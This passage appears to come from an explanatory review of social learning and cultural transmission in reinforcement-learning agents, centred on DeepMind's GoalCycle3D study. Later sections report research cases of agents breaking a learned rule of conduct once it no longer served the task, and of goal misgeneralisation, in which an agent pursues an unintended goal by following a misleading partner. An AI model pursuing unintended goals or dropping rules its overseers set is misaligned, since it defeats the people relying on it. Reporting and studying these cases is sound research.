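where Q is the network's estimate of the return and η is a number that controls how strongly MPO favours the better actions. It then trains the policy to make the actions with larger weights more likely. If η is 1 and two actions have values of 1 and 0, the first gets about 2.7 times the weight of the second. If all the actions have the same value, they get the same weight and the policy has nothing to learn.

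The agent earns reward only by visiting goals itself. The best agent trained for more than 300 hours at about 4 million steps an hour, or over 1.2 billion steps in total. The weights stay fixed during testing, so anything the agent learns from a new demonstration must be held in its memory.

The team calls its method MEDAL-ADR, after five ingredients:

- Memory (M) is a recurrent layer that carries a summary of 512 numbers from one step to the next.
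- The expert (E) is one of the scripted bots.
- Expert dropout (D) hides the expert at random times within an episode, so the agent sometimes has to continue alone.
- The attention loss (AL) trains the network to estimate where the other player is.
- Automatic domain randomisation (ADR) makes the tasks harder and more varied as the agent improves.

### How the attention loss works

The network takes the memory summary and the agent's current action, passes them through two small layers, and outputs a guess at the other player's current position relative to the agent. The loss is the sum of the errors in the three coordinates:

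L_AL = |x − x̂| + |y − ŷ| + |z − ẑ|

where (x, y, z) is the true relative position and (x̂, ŷ, ẑ) is the guess. Suppose the expert is 6 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right on flat ground, and the network's guess is 5 metres ahead and 1 metre to the left. The errors are 1 and 3, so the loss is 4. (The network actually predicts rescaled coordinates, which makes the numbers smaller.)

The true position comes from a second sensor, which measures exactly where the nearest other player is. Only the loss uses this reading. The network never receives it as an input, so a trained agent can do without the sensor. The loss is zero when the expert is hidden.

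Like a prediction loss, the attention loss doesn't reward copying. If the network locates the expert exactly, the loss is zero whether the agent follows, stands still or walks away. The agent has to learn from the task's own reward how to use that information.

The attention loss is still a stronger built-in bias than the prediction loss that Ndousse and colleagues used. Their loss covered the whole image, while the DeepMind team chose the one object that mattered and supplied an exact measurement of it. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the 2022 preprint of the study, the team writes that reinforcement learning on "environment reward alone" is enough, given suitable task variation and "attention biases". Here "alone" means that the agent gets no reward for copying, which is true, but the attention loss also shapes the network.

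The team multiplies the attention loss by 10 before adding it to MPO's own loss. An appendix to the 2022 preprint reports how sensitive the results were to three choices:

- A larger weight made the agent pay more attention to the expert and use it better, which is why the team settled on 10.
- Predicting the expert's present position worked better than predicting a past or future one.
- Adding noise to the true positions made little difference.

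The published version gives the weight but leaves out these tests. The first result shows that the benefit increased with the strength of the loss, so somebody who tried the method with a much smaller weight might conclude that it didn't work.

The second result is a little surprising, because Ndousse and colleagues thought that predicting the future had helped their novices. The comparison isn't direct, however. Ndousse and colleagues used prediction a single step ahead, which the DeepMind team didn't try because very little changes in one step of the three-dimensional simulation.

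### Taking the ingredients away

To find out which ingredients mattered, Bhoopchand and colleagues removed them one at a time. Except when removing ADR, they trained the agents on five-goal games in worlds 20 metres across with almost no obstacles, and tested them in empty worlds. This easy setting gave the weakened agents a better chance. They ran each version with ten random seeds.

The agent with memory, an expert, dropout and the attention loss learned the task. Without any one of memory, the expert or the attention loss, the average score was zero, and so was the cultural transmission score. (Dropout had a different effect, because agents without it could still follow an expert they could see.)

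Without an expert, the agent had to work out the order alone in every episode. Videos show that it learned to avoid the goals. This is a poor result even for a cautious strategy, since touching one goal and then stopping earns 1 point, and the reward-only novices in the original Goal Cycle learned to do that. The size of the goals may explain the difference. The five spheres take up about a fifth of this small world, so an agent that moves around much is likely to hit a wrong one.

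**No memory.** The team replaced the recurrent layer with an ordinary layer of the same size. We would expect this agent to forget the route once the expert was gone, but it also failed to score by following the expert, which shouldn't need much memory in an open world. One possible explanation is that an agent with no memory loses track of the expert whenever the expert falls between its rays.

The agent trained **without the attention loss** still had a memory and shared its world with a skilled expert for much of the time. According to the team, it treated other agents as "noisy background information" and tried to learn as if it were alone.

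With ten seeds and an average of zero, there is little doubt that the attention loss made the difference in this setup. It is less clear that the agent needed this particular loss. The team didn't try an image-prediction loss like the one Ndousse and colleagues used. For its comparison with the "previous state-of-the-art", it used its own agent without dropout, which still had the attention loss.

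The agent without the attention loss also trained with expert dropout, so the expert kept disappearing, which makes it harder to discover that the expert is useful. The ablations don't include a purer test of reward alone, in which the expert stays visible throughout.

### An expert worth following, and agents that ignored it

These results are puzzling because novices in the experiments by Borsa and colleagues learned to follow an expert from reward alone when the expert knew where a hidden goal was. The expert in GoalCycle3D also has hidden information, the correct order, which it demonstrates repeatedly. An agent that simply followed the expert would score about as well. Yet the agents without an attention loss scored zero. Even when an expert has valuable hidden information, an agent may not learn from reward alone to watch it.

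There are several differences between the two settings that might explain this, and nobody has tested them separately.

The first is the penalty. In Borsa and colleagues' rooms, a wandering novice lost only time and gained reward from any goal it found. In GoalCycle3D, an agent that wanders through the goals loses points on average, so it learns to avoid them. Its reward is then zero at every step and all its actions have about the same value, which leaves MPO no basis for favoring one over another. The reward-only novices in Goal Cycle stopped learning after their first point for much the same reason.

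The second difference is how easy it is to see the expert. In the basic version of the rooms, the expert had its own layer of the map, where nothing else could appear. In GoalCycle3D, the agent sees the expert only when a few of the 196 rays hit it. The input includes the label "avatar", but the agent has no reason to give it more weight than the label "terrain" until it has benefited from following the expert.

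The agent also has to follow the expert for longer before it gains anything from doing so. In the rooms, following the expert once was enough to reach the goal. In GoalCycle3D, the first goal gives a point with or without an expert, so following helps only if the agent stays with the expert from one goal to the next. It has to do this while still learning to use a body with five continuous controls.

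The attention loss directly addresses only the second of these. The penalties remain, and the body is just as hard to control. But once the memory contains the expert's position, moving towards the expert becomes a simple rule, and an agent that tries it will collect several points in a row. That seems to be enough to start learning before the penalties discourage the agent.

Cook and colleagues, including Edward Hughes from the DeepMind study, provide some evidence that agents can learn from an expert without an attention loss if the world is easier. They designed Goal Sequence, a small environment similar to Goal Cycle. The agent has to visit three types of goal on a 7-by-7 grid in a hidden order that doesn't repeat, and it sees only the 3-by-3 patch in front of it. During training, an expert with full information was always visible in the first attempt at each new task, less often in each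 later attempt, and never in the last. The agents learned from the expert with no extra losses, so a hidden order, a partial view and an expert that disappears don't by themselves make an attention loss necessary. But the two studies differ in the learning algorithm, the controls, the size of the world and how the expert disappears, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

In the survival game of Ye and colleagues, by contrast, adding a loss for predicting the other players didn't help. Knowing where the expert is doesn't help an agent much if it has little to gain from following the expert.

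### Keeping the expert useful

An expert is useful only as long as the agent can't do equally well alone. To keep the agent learning from others, the team had to make the tasks hard enough that watching the expert still helped, but not so hard that the agent couldn't follow. The team calls this range of difficulty a "Goldilocks zone".

ADR, which OpenAI had earlier used to train a robot hand, adjusts the difficulty automatically. In GoalCycle3D it controls seven settings: the size of the world, two properties of the bumps, the density of tall obstacles and of flat ones, the expert's speed, and how often the expert appears or disappears. Each setting has a range that starts narrow, and the program draws the values for each new task from these ranges.

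Every ten minutes, after 30 to 50 episodes, the program draws new tasks. In some of them it fixes one setting at the end of its range. It then runs three special episodes to measure the agent's cultural transmission score. If c is the average score at the upper end of a range, that end moves as follows:

- up by one step if c is above 0.85
- down by one step if c is below 0.75
- not at all if c is in between

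The lower end moves the opposite way. For example, if the worlds are 20 to 22 metres across and the agent scores 0.88 in the 22-metre worlds, the range becomes 20 to 23 metres.

OpenAI's version used the agent's ordinary score. Here, that would make the program mistake the lower scores in larger worlds for failure.

One weakness of the rule is that it narrows the range when the cultural transmission score is low, whether the task is too hard for the agent to follow the expert or so easy that the agent doesn't need the expert. Narrowing the range usually makes the tasks easier, which would give an agent that had already become independent even less reason to follow the expert. The method therefore depends on the tasks becoming harder before the agent becomes independent.

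When ADR controlled only the size of the world, the cultural transmission score rose to nearly 1 and then stayed above 0.7, while the worlds grew from 16 to 37 metres across. Without ADR, an agent that started in the same small worlds had stopped using the expert by the end of training.

Training went less smoothly when ADR controlled all seven settings. For about 100 hours the agent learned to use the expert in small, simple worlds. Then the ranges began to widen, and the agent's score on the held-out tasks dropped. The score recovered at around 150 hours, after ADR had paused the expansion. After 200 hours the upper limit on world size fell sharply and stayed unstable for a long time. The team thinks this happened because ADR adjusts each setting separately, so several can become harder at once.

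### Complex worlds without the adjustment

To test ADR itself, the team trained two other agents with memory, an expert, dropout and the attention loss, but without the gradual increase in difficulty. One trained from the start on tasks as hard as those at the end of the ADR run. The other trained on tasks drawn at random from the full range of difficulty. The test worlds were 32 metres across, with obstacles that required jumping and detours. The team again used ten seeds for each kind of agent.

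| Difficulty of the training tasks | Result in complex worlds |
|---|---|
| Adjusted by ADR | Highest score and most cultural transmission |
| Random mixture from the start | About half as much cultural transmission |
| Hardest from the start | Hardly learned at all |

The agent that started with the hardest tasks had everything that was enough in empty worlds. But before it could benefit from following the expert, it had to learn to jump, get around obstacles and keep track of an expert that often went out of view. Borsa and colleagues' novices likewise did better when their layouts grew in stages.

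The agent with the random mixture had easy tasks, but it also spent much of its training on tasks that were still too hard for it to learn from. This may be why it learned only half as well. A longer training run might have narrowed the gap.

ADR therefore has a different role from the other ingredients. Bhoopchand and colleagues say that cultural transmission can emerge without it, as it did in the small worlds, but they needed ADR to maintain the ability and extend it to harder worlds.

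### New worlds and new games

In these tests, an expert bot was present for the first 900 steps and absent for the next 900. The team divided the agent's total score by the expert's score from its 900 steps. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing gets 1, and one that also remembers perfectly gets 2.

The best agent scored between 1 and 2 in most worlds, including some with settings up to 20% outside the range it had trained on. It did worse as the ground became bumpier or the obstacles denser. When terrain and obstacles were both near the hardest levels tested, its score fell below 1, meaning it could still follow the expert almost perfectly but could not remember the route. World size had the clearest effect. Each lap of a larger world takes more steps, so the agent has to remember a longer demonstration. The team suggests that more training and a larger memory would help.

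The agent had trained only with five goals, and it could remember any five-goal route, including routes that crossed themselves several times. It could also remember four-goal routes, and six-goal routes without crossings. In six-goal games with many crossings, it could still follow the demonstrator perfectly but remembered the route less reliably. So it can't have learned just one pattern of movement that fits five goals, but there was a limit to how complicated a route it could learn from a single episode.

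These results describe the most successful agent rather than a typical one. The team chose a point in that agent's training when the ranges had become wide and the cultural transmission score was at least 0.80. Studying the best agent is a reasonable way to see what the method can achieve, but another training run might not do as well.

The recorded human player was a larger change from the scripted bots. The human saw the world through an ordinary camera view and steered with a keyboard, whose controls are either fully on or fully off. The agent had a cultural transmission score of 0.85 with these recordings, in empty worlds with four goals, which shows that it hadn't just learned to follow things that move like bots.

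Bhoopchand and colleagues are less clear about how unfamiliar the worlds were. In the main text, they say the empty test worlds were 20 metres across, which is within the training range. In the supplement, they count all the human tests as outside that range because training never reached 32 metres. If the main text is right, the score of 0.85 shows that the agent could cope with a new kind of expert and a new number of goals, but it doesn't show that the agent could cope with larger worlds.

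### The social neuron

The attention loss should leave information about the expert in the agent's memory. To test this, the team ran trained agents for 200 episodes and recorded, at every step, the 512 numbers in the memory summary and whether the expert was present. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the expert's presence from these numbers alone. The classifier learned a weight for each number (or neuron), which showed how much it relied on that neuron.

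For agents trained with the attention loss, the classifier was very accurate and relied almost entirely on a few neurons, which had more than 90% of the total weight. The activity of one of these neurons changed sharply when the expert appeared or disappeared, so the team named it the social neuron. For the agent trained without the attention loss, the classifier was much less accurate, and no neuron stood out. The results were similar across ten runs.

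The team also replaced all the recorded numbers with random ones, except those from the social neurons. The classifier still reliably detected whether the expert was present, which showed that this information was concentrated in those few neurons.

Bhoopchand and colleagues call these replacements causal interventions, but they changed the classifier's input after the agent had finished acting. The experiment shows that the memory contains information about the expert's presence, but not that the agent uses those neurons to decide where to go. Testing that would require changing the neurons while the agent was acting, and seeing whether it stopped following or behaved as if the expert had left.

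Another, simpler explanation for the difference between the agents is that the one without the attention loss had never learned the task, so it had no use for information about the expert. We can't tell whether the loss put that information in the memory directly, or whether it got the agent to follow the expert and the reward then trained it to store the information. The team says only that the loss was "at least partly responsible". Mon-Williams and colleagues found that agents in a cooking game learned to represent their partners without such a loss when doing so helped them earn more reward.

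A second neuron became active whenever the agent was inside a goal, whether or not the expert was there. It responded even when the goal gave no reward, so it seems to have represented the goal, or an expected reward, rather than the reward itself.

### How minimal is the minimal set?

The team calls its ingredients a "minimal sufficient" set. The ablations support this only narrowly. In GoalCycle3D, with this learning algorithm, removing any one ingredient makes the agent worse at what the team wanted it to do. Removing ingredients one at a time can't rule out that a different, smaller set would also work.

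Bhoopchand and colleagues consider memory clearly necessary, and expert dropout probably essential for an agent that has to remember a demonstration. They are less sure about the attention loss. How much it is needed depends on how noticeable the expert is compared with everything else in the world, and they expect that it could become unnecessary in a simple enough environment or with a powerful enough learning algorithm. Goal Sequence appears to be a simple enough environment. But they also point out that human infants have attentional biases from a very young age, and that many animals are naturally drawn to the way living things move. An attention bias might therefore be a useful general shortcut even where it isn't strictly necessary.

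The team also doubts that the method would work everywhere. It requires a good expert that the agent can see and the designer can hide, and a way to generate many different tasks. A programmer can write a bot that walks between goals in a known order, but nobody can write an expert bot for most interesting tasks. They suggest instead training successive generations of agents, so that each can learn from the one before.

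GoalCycle3D also makes learning easier in several ways. Episodes are short, the correct order stays the same throughout an episode, all the goals are visible, and no mistake is permanent. The first reward is easy to find because any goal gives it. In the key room from the first section, the only reward comes at the end. With an attention loss, a novice in that room would learn where the expert was standing, but it would still have to follow the expert through the whole sequence, including the key, before it got any reward from which to learn that following was worthwhile.

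## Does the agent keep the skill when the expert leaves?

An agent can store what it learned from an expert in its weights and in its memory. The weights hold whatever stays useful from one episode to the next, such as the fact that keys open doors. The memory, which is wiped when each episode ends, holds what the agent has seen in the current episode, such as which door the expert just used. An agent may be good at retaining one kind of information and bad at retaining the other.

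### Waiting in the starting room

The novices that Borsa and colleagues trained had followed the expert to many goals but had not learned the layout, since following never required it. Without the expert, a novice went to a goal if it could see one. Otherwise it stayed in its starting room and waited for the expert to appear.

The goal moved between episodes, so no novice could memorize its location from the expert and use it later. An independent novice could instead learn the layout of the rooms and an efficient order for searching the corners.

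To break the dependence, the team continued training and hid the expert with a probability that rose in stages, from 0.25 to 0.5, 0.75 and finally 1. The first stage lasted 250,000 training steps, a quarter of the normal training time for one layout. (They write that they "decrease" the probability to 0.5, but this must be a slip, because they also describe it as increasing until the novice is on its own.)

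The paper doesn't specify whether the expert was hidden independently at each step or for whole episodes. With a 0.25 probability of hiding the expert, hiding it step by step would produce gaps averaging 1.33 steps, which would barely affect a novice with memory. Hiding it by episode would leave the novice alone in a quarter of episodes.

By the end, the novice could handle the rooms alone, which shows that dependence on an expert is reversible. It's unclear whether the expert left the novice better off, because the team reports no scores for this test and no comparison with a novice that trained alone for the same time. The novice may have learned to search the rooms by trial and error in the last stage, when the expert was never visible.

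### A skill that fades beside experts

In Goal Cycle, a novice lost a skill it already had. Ndousse and colleagues tested it alone at many points during training, and it did well for about the first 500,000 episodes. Its solo score then began to fall, while its score beside experts kept rising. It now avoided exploring when alone.

This results from how the novice was trained. A novice that waits for an expert to find the order avoids risking a penalty, so training favoured waiting. The novice was never alone in training, so forgetting how to explore did it no harm there.

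The team then went back to the novice as it was at about 500,000 episodes and changed the mixture to 75% of episodes alone and 25% with experts. The novice kept its ability to solve the game alone, and it still did about as well beside experts as the novice that always had them, in both the three-goal and the four-goal game.

It also beat agents that had only ever trained alone, but those were easy to beat because they stopped after their first point. The result comes from a single seed and a single mixture, and the team says it didn't explore other mixtures thoroughly. The switch came before the solo skill had faded, so the experiment shows how to preserve such a skill but not how to restore it.

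Whether the novice keeps the skill also depends on how it uses the expert. In the grid simulations of Keßler and colleagues, the expert left after ten of twenty episodes. Followers without an internal map then did badly, while learners that had received a bonus for the expert's actions stayed at the level they had reached, with or without a map. The bonus had gone directly into their values for every square the expert crossed. Followers learned only from their own steps, which stayed close to the expert's path, so their values were unreliable elsewhere. Only followers with a map could plan new routes.

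In a second experiment, the team also swapped the values of two reward sites when the expert left. The stored bonuses now pointed some learners to the wrong place, and their scores dropped at first, but all the learners with a map recovered. The team tuned the social learners' settings for the ten episodes with the expert, but tuned the solitary learners' settings for all twenty. This probably made the followers look worse than necessary, because nothing in the tuning discouraged them from relying on the expert too much.

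Training can also erase social behaviour once the people who taught it are gone. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), agents learned a rule of conduct while training with people, then trained without them in a sandbox where breaking the rule served the task better. By the end, a network that trained only on its new experience broke the rule every time, in every run. A network that also replayed all its earlier experience broke it with a probability of at most 0.0001. Replay also preserved rule-breaking when the sandbox came first. A network with full replay still broke the rule about 10% of the time after 20,000 rounds of training with people. In this study and in Goal Cycle, agents kept the behaviour that their training continued to exercise.

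An agent has more trouble keeping a skill if the other party also supplied its reward. In *Value Internalization* (2024), a caregiver rewarded an agent for doing a task and left halfway through training, and the agent's performance quickly dropped to zero. The proposed remedy is a second model that learns to predict the caregiver's rewards and supplies them after the caregiver leaves. Novices in Goal Cycle don't need such a model, because the goals still give points after the experts leave.

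### Hiding the expert within an episode

Mixing in solo episodes preserves skills in the weights, but it doesn't teach an agent to remember a demonstration it has just seen. To teach this, Bhoopchand and colleagues hid the expert for parts of each episode. At every step, the expert switched between visible and hidden with a small probability p. If p were 1/300, for example, each stretch would last 300 steps on average, and an episode of 1,800 steps would contain about six switches.

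This expert dropout changes which behaviour earns the most reward. An agent that perfectly follows an always-visible expert gets the full score, so remembering the order of the goals adds nothing. When the expert is hidden half the time, a perfect follower with no memory earns only about half as much as an agent that remembers the order. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore teach the agent to remember it without a separate reward for memory.

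*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* compared agents trained with and without dropout in small five-goal worlds, using ten seeds for each. The agents that always saw the expert learned faster but couldn't continue after it left. The agents trained with dropout scored higher on cultural transmission, both in training and on held-out tasks.

To measure how long the memory lasted, the team divided one very long episode into ten trials of 900 steps each. The goals stayed in the same places throughout, but the expert was present only in the first trial. The agent trained without dropout failed as soon as the expert had gone. The best agent trained with dropout continued to score well for several trials, whether the expert had been a bot or the recorded human player. Its training episodes had lasted at most 1,800 steps, so it remembered for longer than its training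 had required.

The two agents in this test apparently differed in more than dropout, because only the better one had trained on tasks that gradually became harder. The comparison in small worlds is therefore clearer evidence of dropout's effect. The test also doesn't show how long the agent can remember a demonstration without using it, because the agent kept walking the route after the expert left, and each lap may have refreshed its memory. A stricter test would keep the agent away from the goals for a while before letting it continue.

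### From following to experimenting

Dropout had another effect in a simple world that never became harder. The agent went through four phases, and in the last of them it no longer needed the expert. The world was flat and empty, with four goals. (The 2022 preprint gives its width as 16 metres, and the 2023 version as 20.)

The table shows how the cultural transmission score changes from phase to phase. The agent's scores are invented, and the expert always earns 20.

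| Phase | Main behaviour | A_solo | A_full | A_half | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explores and learns to move | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Follows the expert | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Remembers the route | 0 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 4 | Finds the order by experiment | 21 | 22 | 22 | 0.05 |

The agent performs best in phase 4, but its cultural transmission score is close to zero because it can now earn almost all the reward without the expert. A falling score can therefore mean either that an agent has forgotten how to use the expert or that it no longer needs the expert, and only the solo score distinguishes these cases.

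The expert had so little left to offer because the agent could easily work out the order alone. With four goals and either direction allowed, the order depends only on which goal is opposite the first one, A. Suppose the agent goes from A to B. If it loses a point, B is opposite A and the agent knows the whole order. If it gains a point, B is next to A, and the agent can try C. If it gains a point there too, C is opposite A, and if it loses one, D is.

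An agent that reasons this way needs to visit at most one wrong goal per episode, and it averages two-thirds of a wrong visit. Each wrong visit loses a point and takes time in which the agent could have earned roughly one more. The expert's knowledge therefore adds about 1.3 points per episode. A scripted player that knew the order averaged 20.4 points in a four-goal game, even in a larger world with longer walks.

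Yet agents that trained without an expert never discovered this strategy and learned to avoid the goals instead. Bhoopchand and colleagues conclude that learning from the expert was a step towards learning alone. By phase 3, the agent had learned that visiting goals in the right order earns reward, and it could store an order in memory. It only had to learn to find that order through its own attempts, which it could practise whenever dropout hid the expert too early.

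The novice in Goal Cycle developed in the opposite direction, from exploring alone to depending on experts. The games differ in several ways, but the difference in how often an expert was visible during training is enough to explain this. The Goal Cycle novice always had experts in its training episodes, so it gained nothing from being able to manage alone, whereas the agent in the three-dimensional game often had to manage without one.

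Phase 4 is the best outcome for somebody who wants an agent that can do the task alone. But the DeepMind team wanted an agent that would keep learning from demonstrators, so they kept it from reaching phase 4 by making the worlds harder as training went on.

### Passing skills down the generations

If an agent can learn from an expert and then act alone, it can also serve as the expert for the next agent. Cook and colleagues tested whether skill would build up along such a chain. They would count the chain as a success if the last generation did better than a single agent with as much experience as all the generations combined. They tested both kinds of retention and averaged the results over ten seeds.

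**Accumulation in memory.** The team first trains one set of weights beside an artificial expert that knows the full state but makes some mistakes. The agent gets K attempts at each task, numbered from k = 0, and at each step it sees the expert with probability

p = 1 − k/(K − 1)

With four attempts, the probabilities are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so the agent has to finish alone.

The weights then stay fixed, and the artificial expert is removed. A first generation of agents attempts a new task. The next generation starts with blank memories, watches its predecessors repeat their final attempt, and then demonstrates the task to the generation after it. Only visible behaviour passes from one generation to the next. In two of the three tasks, the team also selects the best predecessor for the new agents to watch.

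In the digit task, the agent has to predict a sequence of up to 24 digits, with three possible digits at each place, and an attempt ends at the first mistake. An agent that guesses at random beyond the part it knows gets only half a digit further on average. In four attempts it can discover only a small part of the sequence, but a successor that copies this part can use its own attempts on the rest.

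In **accumulation in weights**, the version described earlier, each generation trains from scratch, and the probability that it sees its predecessors falls steadily from 1 at the start of training to 0 at the end. Borsa and colleagues used a schedule with sudden steps instead.

Besides the digit task and Goal Sequence, the team used a version of the travelling salesperson problem, in which an agent must visit every city once by a short route without seeing where all the cities are. Each move to a new city earns

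(√2 − d)/√2

where d is the distance travelled. The cities lie in a square with sides of length 1, so √2 is the longest possible move and earns nothing, while a move of 0.3 earns about 0.79. Returning to a city costs a point and ends the attempt.

| Task | Accumulation in memory | Accumulation in weights |
|---|---|---|
| Digit sequence | Beat single agents, and also the imperfect experts used in training | One step of accumulation beat solo training five times as long |
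| Goal Sequence | Beat single agents, but scores usually dipped in the last attempt or two | Beat a single agent trained for as long as four steps of accumulation |
| Travelling salesperson | Routes became shorter over the generations | Two generations beat solo training as long as five, with less improvement afterwards |

The dip in Goal Sequence came when the agents could rarely or never see their predecessors. The agents remembered most of the order but still relied somewhat on the demonstrations.

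The comparison for accumulation in memory is not entirely fair, because the single agents had no artificial expert in training. They used RL², a standard method that trains a network with memory to learn within an episode. Some of the chain's advantage may come from the expert rather than from the succession of generations. A better control would train a single agent beside the same expert and then give it as many attempts as the whole chain. In the salesperson task, the single agent trained on very long episodes made no meaningful progress, so the team could compare the chain only with an agent trained on shorter ones.

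The results for weights are more convincing because they involved no artificial expert. Cook and colleagues attribute them to primacy bias, the tendency of a network to settle too early on what it learned first. A new generation starts fresh but can still see what the last one achieved. To test this explanation, they reset the final two layers of a single agent's network while it trained on the digit task. Resets helped, but combining them with accumulation helped more than either did alone, so a fresh start is only part of the benefit.

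In both versions, however, several agents learned in parallel in each generation. The comparisons appear to count only one agent's experience, which makes the chains look more efficient than they were.

### Accumulation since 2024

Later work on accumulation has mostly used language models, which can pass on knowledge in words. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, built chains of ten agents that played simple video games with unknown rules. Each agent had only two lives, then wrote advice for the next. The agents represent possible rules as small programs, T, and judge them by both their own experience E and the advice L:

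P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

Suppose the advice is to avoid yellow objects. A language model estimates how likely a player would be to write this if yellow objects were deadly and if they were harmless. Rules that make yellow objects deadly then become more probable, and the agent doesn't have to lose a life to learn this. Colas and colleagues report that written advice carried knowledge across generations and between people and the agents.

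The designers built in both the channel that carries information from these agents' predecessors and the method for interpreting it, so the agents never have to find an expert, keep it in view or work out what it is doing. The experiment therefore shows that knowledge can pass down a chain of agents when each has very little experience of its own, but it doesn't show that agents would learn from reward to use their predecessors.

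*The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025) stores solutions both in an external memory and in the models' weights. A group of language models proposes solutions to problems, a shared memory keeps the best ones, and each model then trains to reproduce them. This training is behavioural cloning, so the models acquire the solutions because their training objective requires it.

In *TerraLingua* (2026), language-model agents leave behind objects that later agents can find and extend. The agents built on each other's creations only when limited resources, limited abilities and lasting shared objects reinforced one another. Greater capability or creativity alone was not enough.

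An agent may even learn from others something it could not have invented itself. In *GlossoGen* (2026), language-model agents developed new languages while working together, and new agents could learn some of these languages, including agents that could not construct one alone.

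## Do agents learn whom not to follow?

Memory and expert dropout help an agent continue a route after the expert has gone, and they work just as well when the route is wrong. An agent that remembers demonstrations better will therefore repeat a bad one for longer. To avoid this, it needs some way to judge whether a particular demonstrator is worth learning from. Researchers call this selective social learning.

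Training only with reliable experts doesn't reward an agent for being selective about whom it follows. Suppose that visiting the goals in the right order earns 20 points per episode. One agent follows every demonstrator, and another follows a demonstrator only as long as this earns it points. If every demonstrator in training is an expert, both agents earn 20 points, so reinforcement learning doesn't favor the selective one.

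The agent that learned to imitate in GoalCycle3D trained with an expert that always knew the correct order. Bhoopchand and colleagues varied the expert's speed and how often it disappeared.

### Following a partner into the wrong goals

As the section on measuring social learning described, this agent copied a wrong route and kept repeating it after the demonstrator had left. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* also reports a test in which a scripted bot showed the correct route for the first 900 steps of an episode and then switched to an incorrect one. The agent had already earned points on the correct route and would probably have continued along it from memory if the bot had disappeared. Instead, it followed the bot into the wrong goals.

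The agent had the information it needed to notice the problem, because its network receives the previous step's reward as an input. In the preprint, penalties weakened the response of the neuron that becomes active inside goals, but only when the agent was alone. If that neuron represents an expected reward, as the researchers think, the agent kept expecting a reward from any goal the expert led it to. But this evidence comes from plots of a few episodes, and nobody altered the neuron to see whether the agent's behaviour changed.

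Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, gave the same trained agent a harder test by pairing it with an "anti-expert", a bot that visited the goals in the worst possible order and stayed visible throughout. The agent followed the bot anyway and scored far worse than a random policy, which usually ends an episode with 0 or 1 point.

A five-goal game shows how bad this can get. Suppose the correct order is A→B→C→D→E→A, in either direction. The route A→C→E→B→D→A never goes between neighbours in that order, so every move loses a point. A follower that makes 20 visits on this route gets 1 point for the first and loses 1 for each of the other 19, ending at −18.

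Yet an agent could also learn the correct order from the anti-expert. Each penalty shows that two goals are not neighbours. After the moves A→C, C→E and E→B, the agent could work out that C must be next to B and D, and that E must be next to A and D. The only order that fits is the correct one, B→C→D→E→A→B. An agent that reasoned from its own rewards could therefore start collecting points after three penalties.

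### Two goals that fit the same training

Shah and colleagues use this agent as an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend, even though the feedback in training was correct. It differs from specification gaming, where the designers reward the wrong thing and the system exploits their mistake. This agent's reward was correct and never depended on following anyone.

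At least two objectives fit the training equally well. One is to visit the goals in the right order, and the other is to follow the partner and repeat its route when it disappears. When the partner is an expert that never makes a mistake, both lead to the same goals in the same order. Two settings of the network's weights can therefore both score well on the training data and still behave differently in a new situation. Which objective an agent learns depends on chance and on what the network and the training method make easy to learn. In this case the attention loss probably favoured following, because it made the partner's position easy to use.

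(A "goal" in this sense is only a description of behaviour. Shah and colleagues don't assume that the network represents a goal internally or wants anything.)

For comparison, they also turned the agent's observations upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This failure did little harm, since a stuck agent reaches few wrong goals. The agent that followed the anti-expert, by contrast, skilfully navigated around obstacles and incurred one penalty after another.

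It's less clear that the agent meets every part of Shah and colleagues' definition. The definition requires that the system be capable of the intended goal in the new situation, which roughly means it could learn to achieve that goal there with a little extra training. They list two skills for this agent, crossing the terrain and imitating another agent. Neither includes finding the order of the goals by experiment, and the agent failed when it had no demonstrator. Agents in an easier four-goal world learned to experiment after they learned to follow, so a little more training might have been enough here too. But even an agent that couldn't experiment could have limited its losses by staying away from the goals after the first few penalties.

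### Clumsy experts, poor experts and bystanders

The same agent coped well with experts whose movements were noisy, even though it had never trained with one. In the 2022 preprint's tests, the team added random noise to the bot's movements and removed the bot after 900 steps. The agent could still work out the route and remember it until the noise exceeded 30%, and it could still follow the bot at 50%. Above 50%, the bot's own behaviour was useless.

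This is evidence that the agent tolerates noise, not that it selects whom to follow. A noisy bot still tries to reach the right goals, so the agent does well by treating whatever the bot does as a demonstration. The same habit lets the anti-expert mislead the agent.

Ndousse and colleagues tested something closer to a poor expert by training novices in Goal Cycle beside imperfect experts, again with a prediction loss. One of five novices outperformed those experts, whereas most did when the experts were nearly optimal. The novices still outperformed agents trained alone, but those agents do poorly in this game. A novice could also do reasonably well here without judging how good the experts were, because an imperfect expert is still worth following much of the time.

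In another test, the team put trained novices in the unfamiliar maze with its usual experts and two agents that moved at random. The novices still did better than the agents they were compared with, including those trained alone or by imitation, so they evidently didn't follow other agents indiscriminately. However, an agent that moves at random is fairly easy to recognise because it doesn't get anywhere. A harder test would use a distractor that walks purposefully to the wrong place.

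These novices might be more selective than the agent in GoalCycle3D, because they had learned to wait until an expert had found the order. The bots in GoalCycle3D knew the order from the start, so the agent would only have lost points by waiting. But a novice that knows when to follow an expert may not know which agents to follow, and Ndousse and colleagues didn't test their novices with an anti-expert.

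They argue that an independent learner, unlike an imitation learner, can learn to avoid an agent if following it brings little reward. This is true while the weights are still changing. Once the weights are fixed, an agent can respond to a bad partner only if it learned during training to change its behaviour within an episode when it receives penalties.

An agent can also learn to use a demonstrator whose interests are opposed to its own. In 2017, Borsa and colleagues ran a preliminary study in which the teacher's goal and the learner's lay in opposite directions in a room. In the fruit task from the 2019 version of their work, the novice learned to take whichever fruit the other agent left. If the interests are opposed in every episode, the novice can always do the opposite of what its partner does, without judging the partner. It has to tell partners apart only if it meets both opposed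 and helpful ones, because doing the opposite would fail with a helpful partner, just as following fails with an anti-expert.

### Training with unreliable partners

Bhoopchand and colleagues propose more or less this remedy. They suggest training with varied experts, including noisy ones and some with different objectives, so that the agent learns whom to learn from and when to explore by itself.

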